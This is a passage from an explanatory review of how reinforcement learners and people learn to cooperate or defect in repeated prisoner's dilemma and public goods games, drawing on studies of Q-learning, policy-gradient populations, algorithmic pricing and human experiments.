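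Once both players mostly defect, their experience reinforces defection. They also rarely reach the states in which a partner might have reciprocated, so they learn little about those states. Even if cooperation became worthwhile, they would be slow to take it up, because the gradient shrinks as the probability of cooperating, x, approaches 0. In the equation that Russell and colleagues derive, the same payoff difference changes a probability of 0.01 about 640 times more slowly than a probability of 0.5.

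### Experiments with pairs of learners

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, tested how much the failure to cooperate depends on the payoffs. They trained pairs of memory-one policy-gradient learners in games that lasted 20 rounds on average. Mutual cooperation paid 1 and mutual defection paid 0. They varied the temptation payoff and set the loss from cooperating with a defector at 1.5 times that payoff. They started each game as if both players had just cooperated, which they considered the most favourable start possible.

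Cooperation emerged reliably only where, by their account, it was already the dominant choice in a single round, so the game was no longer a social dilemma. People learn to cooperate in comparable games. For example, with a temptation payoff of 2, the basin of attraction of always-defect would be 0.14, close to the 0.16 in the New York game in which Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated that no one always defected.

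As a remedy, Lerer and Peysakhovich trained one policy to maximise the two players' total payoff and another to maximise the agent's own. The agent starts with the first, cooperative policy and tracks roughly how much its partner has gained by deviating from cooperation. When this estimate passes a threshold, the agent plays the selfish policy just long enough to make the partner lose more than it gained.

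A longer memory doesn't solve the problem by itself. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained agents that could use the whole history of a 100-round game, some of them with a standard policy-gradient method. Agents that trained only against another learner collapsed to mutual defection. Agents learned to cooperate when they played half of their games against randomly drawn fixed strategies, without being told which kind of partner they had. Many of those fixed strategies respond to their partner's moves to some degree, and they stay equally responsive throughout training.

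### Populations with unequal learning rates

Larger groups of selfish learners can do better than pairs. When McAvoy and colleagues randomly re-paired all 1,000 learners before every update, keeping the same selfish update rule, the average payoff fell at first and then rose to 3, the payoff for mutual cooperation. Small groups did not reliably reach that payoff, and McAvoy and colleagues found no simple threshold for how large a group must be.

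In the model by Wolfe and Plotkin, every learner plays against the whole population and all update at once. They simulated 2,500 learners with reactive strategies, drawing initial values of p and q at random between 0.001 and 0.999. The benefit was 1 and the cost 0.5, so cooperating raises a learner's payoff only against partners whose p − q is above 0.5.

The population converged to always-defect when all learners had the same learning rate, 0.2, but reached generous tit-for-tat when the rates varied between 0.01 and 0.39. Generous tit-for-tat nearly always returns cooperation and, with these payoffs, forgives about half of all defections. With varied rates, the average payoff was almost as high as if everyone always cooperated.

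The difference comes from the slow learners. At the start, the average p − q in the population is about zero, so every learner lowers both p and q. Fast learners soon reach the minimum of both. Once most of the population always defects, a learner seldom encounters cooperation, so its p hardly affects its payoff. Against a population of only defectors, q falls 999 times as fast as p. Slow learners that still have a high p at this stage stop forgiving defection but still return cooperation, which leaves them close to tit-for-tat. If all learners have the same rate, those with a high p lose more of it before this stage.

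In both cases the population reaches a state in which every q is at its minimum, and what happens next depends on how p is distributed. Wolfe and Plotkin prove a theorem about this state. Write s for a player's p − q. Each player contributes

(b·s − c) × (s + 1)

to the others' incentive to cooperate, which is positive if s is above c/b and negative if it is below. If the average contribution is positive and q stays at its minimum, the whole population converges to tit-for-tat. For always-defect the condition is stricter, because learners who already reciprocate give more weight to responsive partners. The average must remain negative even after each positive contribution is multiplied by the largest weight that any learner could give it, which is about 1 / (1 − s)².

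Suppose some players have s = 0.8, which contributes 0.54, and the rest have s = 0, which contributes −0.5. The population converges to tit-for-tat if more than 48% of players have s = 0.8, and to always-defect if fewer than about 3.6% do. The theorem does not determine what happens in between.

The tit-for-tat half of the theorem is an idealisation because q does not stay at its minimum. On the way to tit-for-tat, everyone's p − q eventually exceeds c/b, and every learner then gains by raising q as well. Neither simulated population met either condition when it first reached the unforgiving state. The population with equal rates met the condition for always-defect by step 1,900. The population with unequal rates began to forgive again before it met the condition for tit-for-tat, so the evidence that it ends up cooperating comes from simulation rather than from the theorem.

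Further simulations support the explanation that unequal learning rates work by preserving a high p. When Wolfe and Plotkin gave everyone the same low rate after forgiveness had collapsed, the population that had started with unequal rates still came to cooperate. Introducing unequal rates at that point did not produce cooperation in a population that had started with equal ones. Cooperation also requires a large enough benefit relative to its cost, and in populations of ten learners the outcome often varied from run to run.

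### When caring about the future is enough

A high δ did not help the two learners at the random start, because neither responded to the other, but it does help learners sustain cooperation once they have reached it. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, prove that a set of strategies is stable under learning if, in every state, each strategy's prescribed move earns strictly more in the long run than the alternative. The same condition applies to Q-learning and to actor–critic learning, a policy-gradient method that also estimates the value of each state.

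Two win-stay-lose-shift players pass this test if a defector loses more in the single round of punishment than it gained by defecting. With b = 3 and c = 1, this holds when δ is above 0.5.

The table gives the conditions that Geng and colleagues derive for several settings. The examples use a cost of 1 and a benefit of 5 unless the table gives another value.

| Setting | Cooperative strategy | Stable if | Example |
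|---|---|---|---|
| Same partner every round | Grim trigger | δ > c/b | δ > 0.20 |
| Same partner every round | Win-stay-lose-shift | δ > c/(b − c) | δ > 0.25 |
| Changing partners, whose reputation is visible with probability v | Cooperate with partners in good standing | δ·v > c/b | δ > 0.22 if v = 0.9 |
| Benefit drops from b₁ to b₂ after any defection, until both cooperate | Always cooperate | δ > c/(b₁ − b₂) | δ > 0.33 if b₁ = 5 and b₂ = 2 |

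Tit-for-tat is missing from the table because it is never stable in this sense. Against a tit-for-tat partner, a learner does best by always cooperating if δ is above c/b and always defecting if δ is below it, so it has no reason to play tit-for-tat itself in either case. Grim trigger can also become unstable when δ is high and exploration is rare.

In groups, each member has less influence on what happens next. Geng and colleagues study a public goods game in which the multiplier drops when members defect and recovers only after everyone cooperates. With multipliers of 2.8 and 1.2 and δ close to 1, unconditional cooperation is stable in groups of up to four.

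We can use these conditions to predict whether cooperation would last, but not whether learners will reach it. Always defecting is also stable in the two-player repeated game, and learners need some luck to escape it. Random error in small samples of experience can provide that luck. In simulations with δ = 0.999, Q-learners that initially favoured defection in every state switched to win-stay-lose-shift. Barfuss and Meylahn (2023), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, also studied value-based learners with a memory of one round, and list a strong concern for future rewards, little exploration and a small learning rate among the factors that favour cooperation. Random error helps a pair of policy-gradient learners less. When Wolfe and Plotkin added small random changes to the updates, a large population with equal learning rates came close to generous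 tit-for-tat, but an isolated pair still ended in mutual defection.

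## Q-learning agents in the games that people played

Q-learners sometimes escape mutual defection by luck, as in the simulations by Geng and colleagues. Kasberger and colleagues measured how often pairs of Q-learners end up cooperating in twelve versions of the prisoner's dilemma, and compared the results with those of people who played the same games with other people.

### Twelve versions of one game

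In every version, T = 50, P = 25 and S = 12, as in the New York experiment. R is 32, 40 or 48, and δ is 0.50, 0.75, 0.90 or 0.95. Earlier experiments with people had covered eight of these combinations. The researchers recruited 240 people in Düsseldorf and Potsdam to play the other four, in which R is 40 or 48 and δ is 0.90 or 0.95. Each person played up to 15 supergames, changing partners within a group of ten, and earned 22.54 euros on average.

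The algorithms have a one-round memory and a learning rate of 0.15. Their exploration fades at a rate that gives each entry in the table about 20 visits from random exploration alone. These settings come from a study of pricing by Calvano and colleagues, *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). The same two learners train together until neither has changed its preferred move in any state for 100 million rounds, or until they have played a billion rounds. The researchers then freeze both tables and count how often the pair cooperates over another 1,000 rounds. They train 1,000 pairs for each version of the game. In further runs, exploration fades more slowly, so that each entry gets about 1,000 random visits.

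The table gives the share of moves that were cooperative, next to the basin of attraction of always-defect.

| δ | R | Basin | People | Algorithms, 20 random visits | Algorithms, 1,000 random visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 32 | 1 | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 40 | 0.72 | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 48 | 0.38 | 45% | 3% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 32 | 0.81 | 19% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 40 | 0.27 | 60% | under 1% | 0% |
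| 0.75 | 48 | 0.16 | 68% | 31% | 27% |
| 0.90 | 32 | 0.22 | 36% | 9% | 0% |
| 0.90 | 40 | 0.09 | 80% | 39% | 20% |
| 0.90 | 48 | 0.06 | 89% | 66% | 81% |
| 0.95 | 32 | 0.10 | 52% | 38% | 8% |
| 0.95 | 40 | 0.05 | 83% | 55% | 85% |
| 0.95 | 48 | 0.03 | 88% | 60% | 91% |

In all twelve games, people cooperated more than the algorithms with 20 random visits, and the difference is statistically significant in eight of them. The largest gap is at δ = 0.75 and R = 40, where people cooperated 59.6% of the time and the algorithms 0.35%.

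One large gap, of 41 percentage points (δ = 0.90, R = 40), is not statistically significant. The standard deviation of the algorithm pairs' cooperation rates in that game was 45 points, close to the highest possible for an average of 39%, so most pairs must have cooperated either nearly always or hardly at all. The significance test compares ranks, so it cannot establish that one side is more cooperative if some pairs rank above the human groups and others below them.

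Both people and algorithms generally cooperate more when R and δ are higher, but the algorithms need cooperation to be much safer. People reached 60% cooperation in a game with a basin of 0.27, while the algorithms with 20 random visits passed 50% only in games with a basin of 0.06 or smaller.

More exploration made the algorithms' behavior more extreme. With 1,000 random visits, they cooperated slightly but significantly more than people at δ = 0.95 and R = 40 or 48. In less favorable games, their cooperation fell, for example from 38% to 8% at δ = 0.95 and R = 32.

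Algorithms with longer memories also cooperated less than people. Kasberger and colleagues tested algorithms that remember one, two or three rounds, each with 25 combinations of learning rate and exploration. Averaged over the twelve games, people's cooperation rate was between 20 and 50 percentage points higher than that of every one of these 75 algorithms. An earlier version of the study also tested a language model, GPT-3.5, whose cooperation did not change with R or δ.

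### How people and algorithms cooperate

The researchers could read the strategy of an algorithm with a one-round memory directly from its table of values, but used strategy frequency estimation for people. These are the results at δ = 0.95, for algorithms with 20 random visits.

| Strategy | People, R = 40 | Algorithms, R = 40 | People, R = 48 | Algorithms, R = 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 83% | 19% | 44% | 6% |
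| Grim trigger | 12% | 0% | 49% | 0% |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 0% | 18% | 0% | 10% |
| Win-shift-lose-shift | 0% | 9% | 0% | 64% |
| Always cooperate | 0% | 13% | 0% | 7% |
| Always defect | 3% | 23% | 3% | 3% |

The figures for people include more patient versions of tit-for-tat and grim trigger, which tolerate one or two defections before retaliating. The remaining algorithms follow other rules.

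Win-shift-lose-shift, the most common rule among the algorithms at R = 48, had not appeared in the experimental literature. A player who follows it cooperates if both players defected in the previous round and defects in all other cases. Two such players therefore alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. At R = 48 they each average 36.5 points a round, whereas they would each get 48 if both always cooperated.

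This is why the algorithms cooperate in only 60% of rounds in the most favorable game, although just 3% of them always defect. At R = 48, raising δ from 0.90 to 0.95 also unexpectedly lowers their cooperation from 66% to 60%, because the share that learns win-shift-lose-shift rises from 56% to 64%.

The rule is also easy to exploit. A partner who always defects earns 50 and 25 points in alternate rounds, or 37.5 on average, which is more than each player would earn if both followed the rule. Two players who follow it are therefore never in equilibrium.

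### Why the learners do not notice the better move

Suppose two learners defect in every state. Each keeps updating its estimate for defecting after mutual defection, Q(DD, D), while its estimate for cooperating in that state, Q(DD, C), doesn't change. If Q(DD, D) falls below Q(DD, C), the learner tries cooperating. A learner that does this alone gets 12 points, so its estimate for cooperating drops and it soon goes back to defecting. But if both happen to switch at about the same time, each gets R, and the good payoff makes them more likely to cooperate after the next mutual defection.

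Once both follow win-shift-lose-shift, a learner compares two values after each mutual defection:

- cooperating: R + δ × Q(CC, D)
- defecting: 50 + δ × Q(DC, D)

With accurate estimates, the learner would defect. Its partner will defect in the next round whichever move the learner makes now, and the cycle will start again. Q(CC, D) and Q(DC, D) should therefore be equal, at about 724 points each if δ = 0.95 and R = 48. Defecting would be better by 2 points.

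However, the learner updates some estimates more often than others. It passes through mutual cooperation every second round, so it keeps correcting Q(CC, D). It reaches the state DC, in which it has just defected on a cooperator, only when one of the two players explores. Q(DC, D) may therefore still reflect its value from when both players always defected, about 25 / (1 − 0.95) = 500 points. In that case, the learner wrongly expects a defection to lead to very low payoffs in later rounds. If exploration ends before it has corrected this estimate, the error becomes permanent.

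At R = 48 the rule persists if Q(DC, D) is too low by more than 2 / 0.95, or about 2.1 points. At R = 40 the error has to exceed 10.5 points, which may be why the rule is much rarer there.

More exploration corrects more of these errors. In the four games with the highest R and δ, win-stay-lose-shift becomes the most common strategy once each entry gets 100 or more random visits. But exploration doesn't help when R = 32. With 1,000 random visits per entry at δ = 0.95, 92% of algorithms always defect. Win-stay-lose-shift is not an equilibrium in that game by the condition given earlier, because a defector gains 18 points at once and loses only 7 in the single round of punishment. Kasberger and colleagues count it as an equilibrium, so they find the result surprising.

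### A provable route to cooperation

Two Q-learners can also pass through win-shift-lose-shift on the way to full cooperation. This is the path behind the proof by Bertrand and colleagues that learners with optimistic enough estimates can come to cooperate. Their conditions are easy to follow in the game with R = 40 and δ = 0.75, where permanent mutual defection is worth 100 points and permanent mutual cooperation 160. Suppose that the learners never explore, have just defected, and start with these estimates:

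| Last round | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Both defected | 110 | 120 |
| Both cooperated | 140 | 150 |

Defecting has the higher value in both rows, so both learners defect. We also assume that defecting has the higher value in the two states where only one player defected.

In the first phase, the estimated value of defecting after mutual defection falls from 120 towards its true value of 100. When it drops below 110, both learners start to cooperate after mutual defection, so they now play win-shift-lose-shift.

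In the second phase, the learners alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Defecting after mutual cooperation is worth about 126 in this cycle, so its estimated value falls from 150. When it drops below 140, the learners start to cooperate after mutual cooperation too, which makes their strategy win-stay-lose-shift. From then on they cooperate in every round, and the estimated value of doing so rises to 160.

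The learners would never try cooperating after mutual defection if its starting value were 90 instead of 110. Bertrand and colleagues show that learners with a low enough learning rate and little exploration are very likely to reach one of the two cooperative rules. In their simulations, cooperation disappeared when the learners explored in 20% of rounds. A neural-network version of the algorithm also learned win-stay-lose-shift after initial training against a random opponent.

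The main limitation is that both players use the same table, so they always change strategy together. With separate tables, one learner may switch while the other still defects, and the resulting payoff of 12 quickly discourages the switch. Bertrand and colleagues note that earlier simulations with separate tables still produced cooperation most of the time, but the result depends on the settings. When Kasberger and colleagues gave their separate learners the most optimistic starting values possible in this game, the learners cooperated in only 0.35% of rounds. Their learners begin with a long period of random play, which probably erases most of the initial optimism. At δ = 0.95 and R = 48, however, optimistic values raised cooperation from 60% to 75%.

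### Changing partners

Unlike the people, the algorithms trained with a single partner, so Kasberger and colleagues also ran two variations. In the first, the same two algorithms played many separate supergames, each of which started afresh and ended at a random point. This had little effect on how much they cooperated or the way they did so.

In the second setup, groups of ten algorithms changed partners at random after each supergame, as the people had done. Cooperation stayed below 10% except at δ = 0.95 with R = 40 or 48. Win-shift-lose-shift disappeared, and grim trigger, which fixed pairs hardly ever learned, became the main cooperative strategy.

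The study doesn't establish why. One reason may be that win-shift-lose-shift depends on two learners switching at about the same time, which is harder to arrange among ten. The researchers mention another possible cause, which is that groups of ten trained for longer because all ten had to settle on a strategy before training could end.

By contrast, re-pairing 1,000 policy-gradient learners led to cooperation in the populations that McAvoy and colleagues studied. Those populations were a hundred times larger and used a different learning rule, so the two results do not contradict each other, but changing partners does not always help learners.

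### How fair the comparison is

People have a lifetime of experience that the algorithms lack, but the researchers' measure of cooperation puts people at a disadvantage. The algorithms' rates come only from play after training, when they no longer explore, while people's rates cover every round they played, including any they spent working out the game.

In the four new games, this makes people look less cooperative than they became:

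| δ | R | First supergame | Last supergame | All supergames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 40 | 73% | 86% | 80% |
| 0.90 | 48 | 73% | 99% | 89% |
| 0.95 | 40 | 69% | 93% | 83% |
| 0.95 | 48 | 68% | 93% | 88% |

At δ = 0.95, the algorithms with 1,000 random visits have a small lead over people because of this averaging. They cooperated 85% of the time at R = 40 and 91% at R = 48, while people reached 93% in both games by their last supergame. Algorithms that explored as much but remembered two rounds cooperated 97% and 100% of the time, so some algorithms cooperate at least as much as experienced people in the most favorable games.

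Where cooperation is risky, the averaging probably has the opposite effect, overstating how often experienced people cooperate. Dal Bó and Fréchette found that people learn to defect in such games, so the 8% cooperation rate at δ = 0.50 and R = 32 may include many choices by beginners who later stopped cooperating. The algorithms' rate of zero could be close to that of very experienced people.

This can hardly explain the 59-point gap at δ = 0.75 and R = 40, where only about 11% of people always defect. Kasberger and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that people do better in difficult games because they can interpret each other's behavior and learned to cooperate long before the experiment. They did test the effect of partners, and the gap grew when the algorithms changed partners as people did.

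The amount of exploration is harder to equalise between people and algorithms, because the researchers had to choose an exploration parameter for the algorithms and people have no such parameter. A setting that favours the algorithms at δ = 0.95 and R = 48 hurts them at δ = 0.90 and R = 40, and no setting the researchers tried put the algorithms ahead in every game.

### Pricing algorithms and fading exploration

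Research on Q-learners in this game goes back at least to Sandholm and Crites's *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1996), which examined how well Q-learners performed but did not vary the game's parameters. Much of the recent interest comes from economists who worry that pricing algorithms could learn to collude.

In simulations by Calvano and colleagues, Q-learning agents chose from a list of prices and often learned to keep them above the competitive level. When the researchers made one agent cut its price, prices dropped and then gradually rose again, much as they would if firms punished a rival for undercutting them and then resumed colluding.

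There is some evidence from real markets too. Bertrand and colleagues cite a study by Assad and colleagues of German petrol stations, where algorithmic pricing spread after 2017. Profit margins rose only where several competitors had adopted it.

Other economists doubt that the simulated firms have learned to collude in any meaningful sense. Abada and Lambin argued in 2023 that the high prices come from imperfect exploration. A firm may stop exploring before it finds out that undercutting is profitable. In the same year, Calvano and colleagues proposed distinguishing genuine collusion, in which firms keep prices high by punishing deviations, from spurious collusion, in which they have failed to discover a profitable deviation.

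Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026), in *Learning to Charge More*, show how spurious collusion can arise. Suppose every estimate starts at zero, all profits are positive, and every firm happens to choose the same high price in every period of the exploration phase. Each firm's estimate for that price is then above zero, while its estimates for all other prices are still zero. When exploration ends, each firm therefore keeps the high price forever.

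This exact sequence is unlikely if exploration lasts long, but Chica and colleagues use it to prove that firms lock in high prices with a probability above zero. The same argument shows that firms can also lock in the competitive price, so the outcome depends on what they happen to try. Chica and colleagues also describe tables of estimates that instead produce grim trigger, in which firms actually punish deviations.

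By this standard, much of the cooperation in the study by Kasberger and colleagues is spurious. At δ = 0.95 and R = 48, 71% of the algorithms learned either to always cooperate or to play win-shift-lose-shift, and neither rule punishes a partner for defecting.

We can test the objection by keeping the agents exploring. In one set of runs, Kasberger and colleagues reduced exploration more slowly and never let it fall below 5% of rounds.

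| δ | R | Exploration fades to zero | At least 5% exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 48 | 31% | 16% |
| 0.90 | 40 | 39% | 3% |
| 0.90 | 48 | 66% | 84% |
| 0.95 | 32 | 38% | under 1% |
| 0.95 | 40 | 55% | 74% |
| 0.95 | 48 | 60% | 92% |

The objection holds for the games in the middle, where at least half of the cooperation disappears, and sometimes nearly all of it, but not for the most favorable games, where continued exploration leads to more cooperation. Win-stay-lose-shift becomes more common in those games, which is consistent with genuine cooperation. But so does unconditional cooperation, which involves no punishment.

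### Learners that never stop exploring

A firm whose market keeps changing has good reason to keep exploring. Learners with constant exploration and a constant learning rate switch between strategies indefinitely, so the useful measure is the share of time they spend cooperating. In *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, Meylahn and Schäfer (2026) derive a rule for when learners spend most of their time using cooperative strategies.

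One proposed explanation is that learners leave a strategy when random errors in their estimates reverse the order of two values. This happens more easily when the values are close together, so the strategy with the larger gap between them should last longer. The comparison of always-defect with win-stay-lose-shift uses, for each strategy, the state where this gap is smallest.

Exploration complicates the gaps, so consider first what they are without it. Under always-defect, a single cooperative move costs P − S, which is 13 points in the twelve games. Under win-stay-lose-shift, a single defection gains T − R at once and loses R − P a round later, so it costs δ(R − P) − (T − R). The second cost is larger when

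δ > (T + P − R − S) / (R − P).

At R = 48 the threshold is 15 / 23, or about 0.65. At R = 40 it is 23 / 15. Since δ cannot exceed 1, always-defect is the more stable strategy at any δ, even though win-stay-lose-shift is an equilibrium there once δ is above two thirds. With exploration rate ε, the condition becomes

δ > 2(T + P − R − S) / ( (1 − ε) × [2(R − P) − ε(R + T − P − S)] ).

Exploration makes cooperation harder to maintain. At R = 48 the threshold rises to 0.74 if the learners explore in 5% of rounds and to 0.84 if they explore in 10%.

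Meylahn and Schäfer tested the rule on 13,680 combinations of payoffs and learning parameters, running each combination ten times for 200 million rounds. They scored its predictions on a scale where 1 is perfect and always giving the same answer scores at most 0.5. The rule scored about 0.9 at predicting whether the learners spent most of their time in cooperative strategies, but only 0.6 to 0.7 at predicting whether both players cooperated in most rounds. Near the threshold, one player often cooperates while the other defects, and exploration repeatedly interrupts cooperation under win-stay-lose-shift.

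The rule fits some of the runs with at least 5% exploration. At R = 48, cooperation rises from 16% at δ = 0.75, barely above the threshold, to 84% at δ = 0.90. At R = 40, the rule predicts that defection dominates at any δ, yet the algorithms cooperated 74% of the time at δ = 0.95. Meylahn and Schäfer had tested δ only up to 0.85, because at higher values the results often still depended on the starting estimates after 200 million rounds. Such slow learning makes it hard to tell whether cooperation will last.

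### Cooperation that ends after two million steps

Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025), in *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*, give an example of cooperation that looks permanent and is not. Their two agents have no memory, so they cannot punish anyone. Each has just two estimates, one for cooperating and one for defecting. The agents use Boltzmann exploration, which means that they choose the better-looking move more often, depending on how much better it looks. In the main example, the probability of cooperating is

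1 / (1 + e^(Q(D) − Q(C))).

The payoffs are T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the discount factor is 0.8 and the learning rate is 0.01. In one run, the agents started out cooperating with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7. They soon cooperated almost all the time, and did so for about two million steps before cooperation collapsed. For a while one agent defected nearly always and the other most of the time, and then both began to oscillate without settling.

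The agents cooperated for so long because they update only the estimate for the move they make. While both cooperate, the estimate for cooperating approaches 3 / (1 − 0.8) = 15. Defecting once would be worth 5 + 0.8 × 15 = 17, but an agent that rarely defects has little chance to learn this. If its estimate for defecting is 12 points below its estimate for cooperating, it defects about once in 160,000 steps, and each time it corrects only 1% of the error. Cooperation lasts until these rare corrections close the gap.

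The oscillations have the same cause. An agent that mostly defects is slow to learn that cooperating has become more valuable, and by the time it does, its partner's behavior has changed again. Goll and colleagues show that whether the oscillations persist depends on the discount factor. With these settings, the agents settle down if the discount factor is below about 0.75, each cooperating about 23% of the time, but can oscillate forever if it is higher.

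In their main runs, Kasberger and colleagues measure cooperation after exploration has practically stopped, so those runs are not vulnerable to the same kind of collapse. A pair that has settled on win-shift-lose-shift will keep playing it, because neither learner will again try the move that would correct its estimate.

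## People in public goods and shared-resource experiments

People who play the public goods game usually contribute about half of their tokens at first, then less as the game goes on. Burton-Chellew and West, in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, collected results from 237 such games with 17,940 participants. The average first contribution was 49% of a player's tokens, and contributions fell by 2.4 percentage points a round. Fehr and Gächter cite an older survey of 12 experiments in which 73% of players contributed nothing in the final round.

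People often learn to cooperate in pairs, but in groups they mostly learn to stop. Researchers disagree about why. Some think people are willing to cooperate but cut back when others contribute less. Others think people are slowly learning which choices earn them more, much as a reinforcement learner does.

### Conditional cooperators

Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, asked 44 students in Zurich to fill in a table showing how much they would contribute for each average contribution by the other three members of their group, from 0 to 20 tokens. The answers affected real money because one randomly chosen member of each group contributed whatever their table listed for the others' average, while the other three made unconditional contributions. The students played only once, so nobody could gain by building a reputation, and a selfish player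 would have entered zero in all 21 rows.

Thirteen students, or about 30%, did that. Half of the students, 22 in all, were conditional cooperators, who gave more when others gave more. Only four of them matched the others exactly, and most gave less than the others did. Another six students roughly matched the others up to about 10 tokens, then gave less as the others gave more.

A simple example shows how such a mix produces the decline. Suppose a group has one free rider and three conditional cooperators, who give as much as they expect the others to give on average. At first they expect 10 tokens, so they each give 10. After the first round, each conditional cooperator sees that the others gave (10 + 10 + 0) / 3 = 6.7 tokens on average. If they expect the same again, they each give 6.7 tokens in the second round. The others' average is then 4.4, and contributions keep falling by a third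 every round.

People adjust their expectations more slowly than this. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, had 140 students fill in the same kind of table and also play ten rounds in changing groups, stating in each round how much they expected the others to give. Each new expectation was roughly 0.4 times what the others had just given plus 0.6 times the old expectation. The second row below applies these weights to the same group. The third row has no free rider, but all four members give only 80% of what they expect from the others.

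| Tokens given by each conditional cooperator | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One free rider, expectations adjust at once | 10 | 6.7 | 4.4 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| One free rider, expectations adjust slowly | 10 | 8.7 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| No free rider, everyone gives 80% of what they expect | 8 | 7.4 | 6.8 | 6.2 | 5.7 | 3.8 |

Cooperation can therefore decline without any free riders, although free riders speed up the decline. Fischbacher and Gächter also found this in simulations based on their students' answers. When every simulated player matched the others' contributions exactly, contributions stayed at their starting level. When every player followed the students' average table, which meant giving slightly less than the others, contributions fell almost as they did in the real data, except that they levelled off towards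 the end.

A selfish player in a fixed group may gain by contributing if this encourages the others to contribute. Giving an extra token costs the player 0.6 tokens. In a long game with three perfect matchers, it would lead the others to add three tokens in total over the later rounds, which is worth 1.2 tokens to the player. But in the students' average table, contributions rise by only 0.425 tokens for each extra token that the others give. With three such partners, the player would get back only about 0.24 tokens. People responded somewhat more strongly in actual play than in their tables, so the real return is probably between 0.24 and 1.2 tokens.

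### Learning from payoffs

Burton-Chellew and West think that many players contribute at first because they are unsure how the game works, and that these players then learn from their own earnings that keeping tokens pays more. On this view, people in public goods games resemble independent learners.

This kind of learning should be easier when a player's earnings depend more on the player's own choices. Suppose each token contributed pays a tokens to each of N players. By contributing everything, a player loses at most a share 1 − a of the endowment, while the other players can add up to a(N − 1). Burton-Chellew and West define a player's influence as

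(1 − a) / [ (1 − a) + a(N − 1) ].

In the standard game with a = 0.4 and four players, influence is 0.6 / 1.8, or one third. In larger groups, or with a higher return, other players' contributions make the cost of contributing harder to notice.

In an experiment in Oxford, 216 people put coins into a virtual "black box" and got coins back. They were playing a public goods game, but did not know that other people's choices affected their returns. When players' own choices had a 43% influence on their returns, their contributions fell from 46% to 15% over 16 rounds. When that influence was 11% or 12%, they still contributed just over half at the end. These players are the closest human counterpart to independent learners, since they knew only their own choices and payoffs. Some of them kept "cooperating" because they couldn't detect that it was costing them money.

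The published games followed the same pattern. Contributions fell faster when players had more influence, but influence mattered less when players could see one another's earnings, and so could see directly that people who give less earn more. Burton-Chellew and West also examined ten games in which a was above 1, so that contributing everything was best for both the individual and the group. People still began by contributing only 66%, a shortfall that altruism cannot explain.

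This is good evidence that learning from payoffs affects the speed of the decline. But the comparison uses group averages, so we can't tell from it how many people learn this way. Players in the black-box experiment also didn't get the instructions that players normally have.

*Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* varied what players could see within a single experiment. Contributions fell most when players saw their own payoffs, whether or not they also saw what others gave. More than half of the participants said they wanted to make as much money as possible for themselves.

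### Do players understand the game?

If contributions come from confusion, they should fall when people understand the game better. Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023), in *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, told some players which strategies maximise individual income and which maximise group income. This had no significant effect on their contribution tables, their expectations or their contributions in the repeated game.

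Wang, Li and colleagues, in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, required players to answer ten control questions correctly before starting. By their own test, only 2.5% of players in one study and 4% in another then misunderstood the game. But Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, point out that 74% of players in the second study still got a different question wrong. It asked whether the contribution that maximises a player's earnings in a round depends on what the others contribute. It does not, because contributing nothing always earns the player the most.

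Another test replaces the other group members with computers, which cannot benefit from contributions. Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, object that Wang's participants contributed substantial amounts even when grouped with computers. They add that the study had no comparison group with fewer control questions, so there is no way to tell whether the questions reduced confusion. Wang and colleagues, in *Reply to Strømland et al*, respond that researchers should minimise confusion rather than use it to explain cooperation.

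The contribution table may also encourage people to act like conditional cooperators. Someone who has to fill in a row for every possible contribution by others may assume the researchers want the answers to vary. *De-biasing the Measurement of Conditional Cooperation* (Katuščák and Miklánek, 2025) therefore let some of its 259 participants choose a single fixed contribution, or a random one, instead of filling in the table. It also included a placebo version, in which the rows referred to a random number unrelated to the partner.

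| Share classified as conditional cooperators | Had to fill in the table | Could opt out |
|---|---|---|
| Rows refer to the partner's contribution | 65% | 40% |
| Rows refer to a random number | 29% | 5% |

The standard method clearly exaggerates conditional cooperation. But 40% of people based their contribution on their partner's even when they could easily avoid doing so, while hardly anyone based it on a meaningless number. The 40% figure may not carry over to the standard game, because these participants played in pairs and each contributed token paid each player 0.75 instead of 0.4.

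In *What drives conditional cooperation in public good games?*, Katuščák and Miklánek attributed at least 40% of conditional cooperation to factors such as confusion, and most of the rest to inequality aversion, a dislike of earning more or less than others. Some researchers have since built inequality aversion into the rewards of artificial agents.

Learning alone also can't easily explain what happens when a game restarts. Fischbacher and Gächter cite a 1988 experiment by Andreoni in which contributions declined but recovered after a restart. A player who had merely learned that contributing doesn't pay would have no reason to start contributing again, but a conditional cooperator might do so in the hope that the others will too.

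### Paying to punish free riders

Fehr and Gächter let players punish free riders directly, instead of only by withholding their own tokens. They had 112 students play ten rounds with punishment and ten without, in groups of four that either stayed together or changed every round.

In the rounds with punishment, players saw what each member had contributed and could then assign up to ten punishment points to each of the others. Each point reduced the target's earnings for that round by 10%. Assigning one point cost the punisher 1 token, three points cost 4 and ten cost 30. The screen listed the other members in a new random order every round, so players could not track anyone's contributions from one round to the next.

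The students behaved very differently from selfish players, who, by backward induction, would never pay to punish and would contribute nothing throughout. The table gives the students' average contributions out of 20 tokens.

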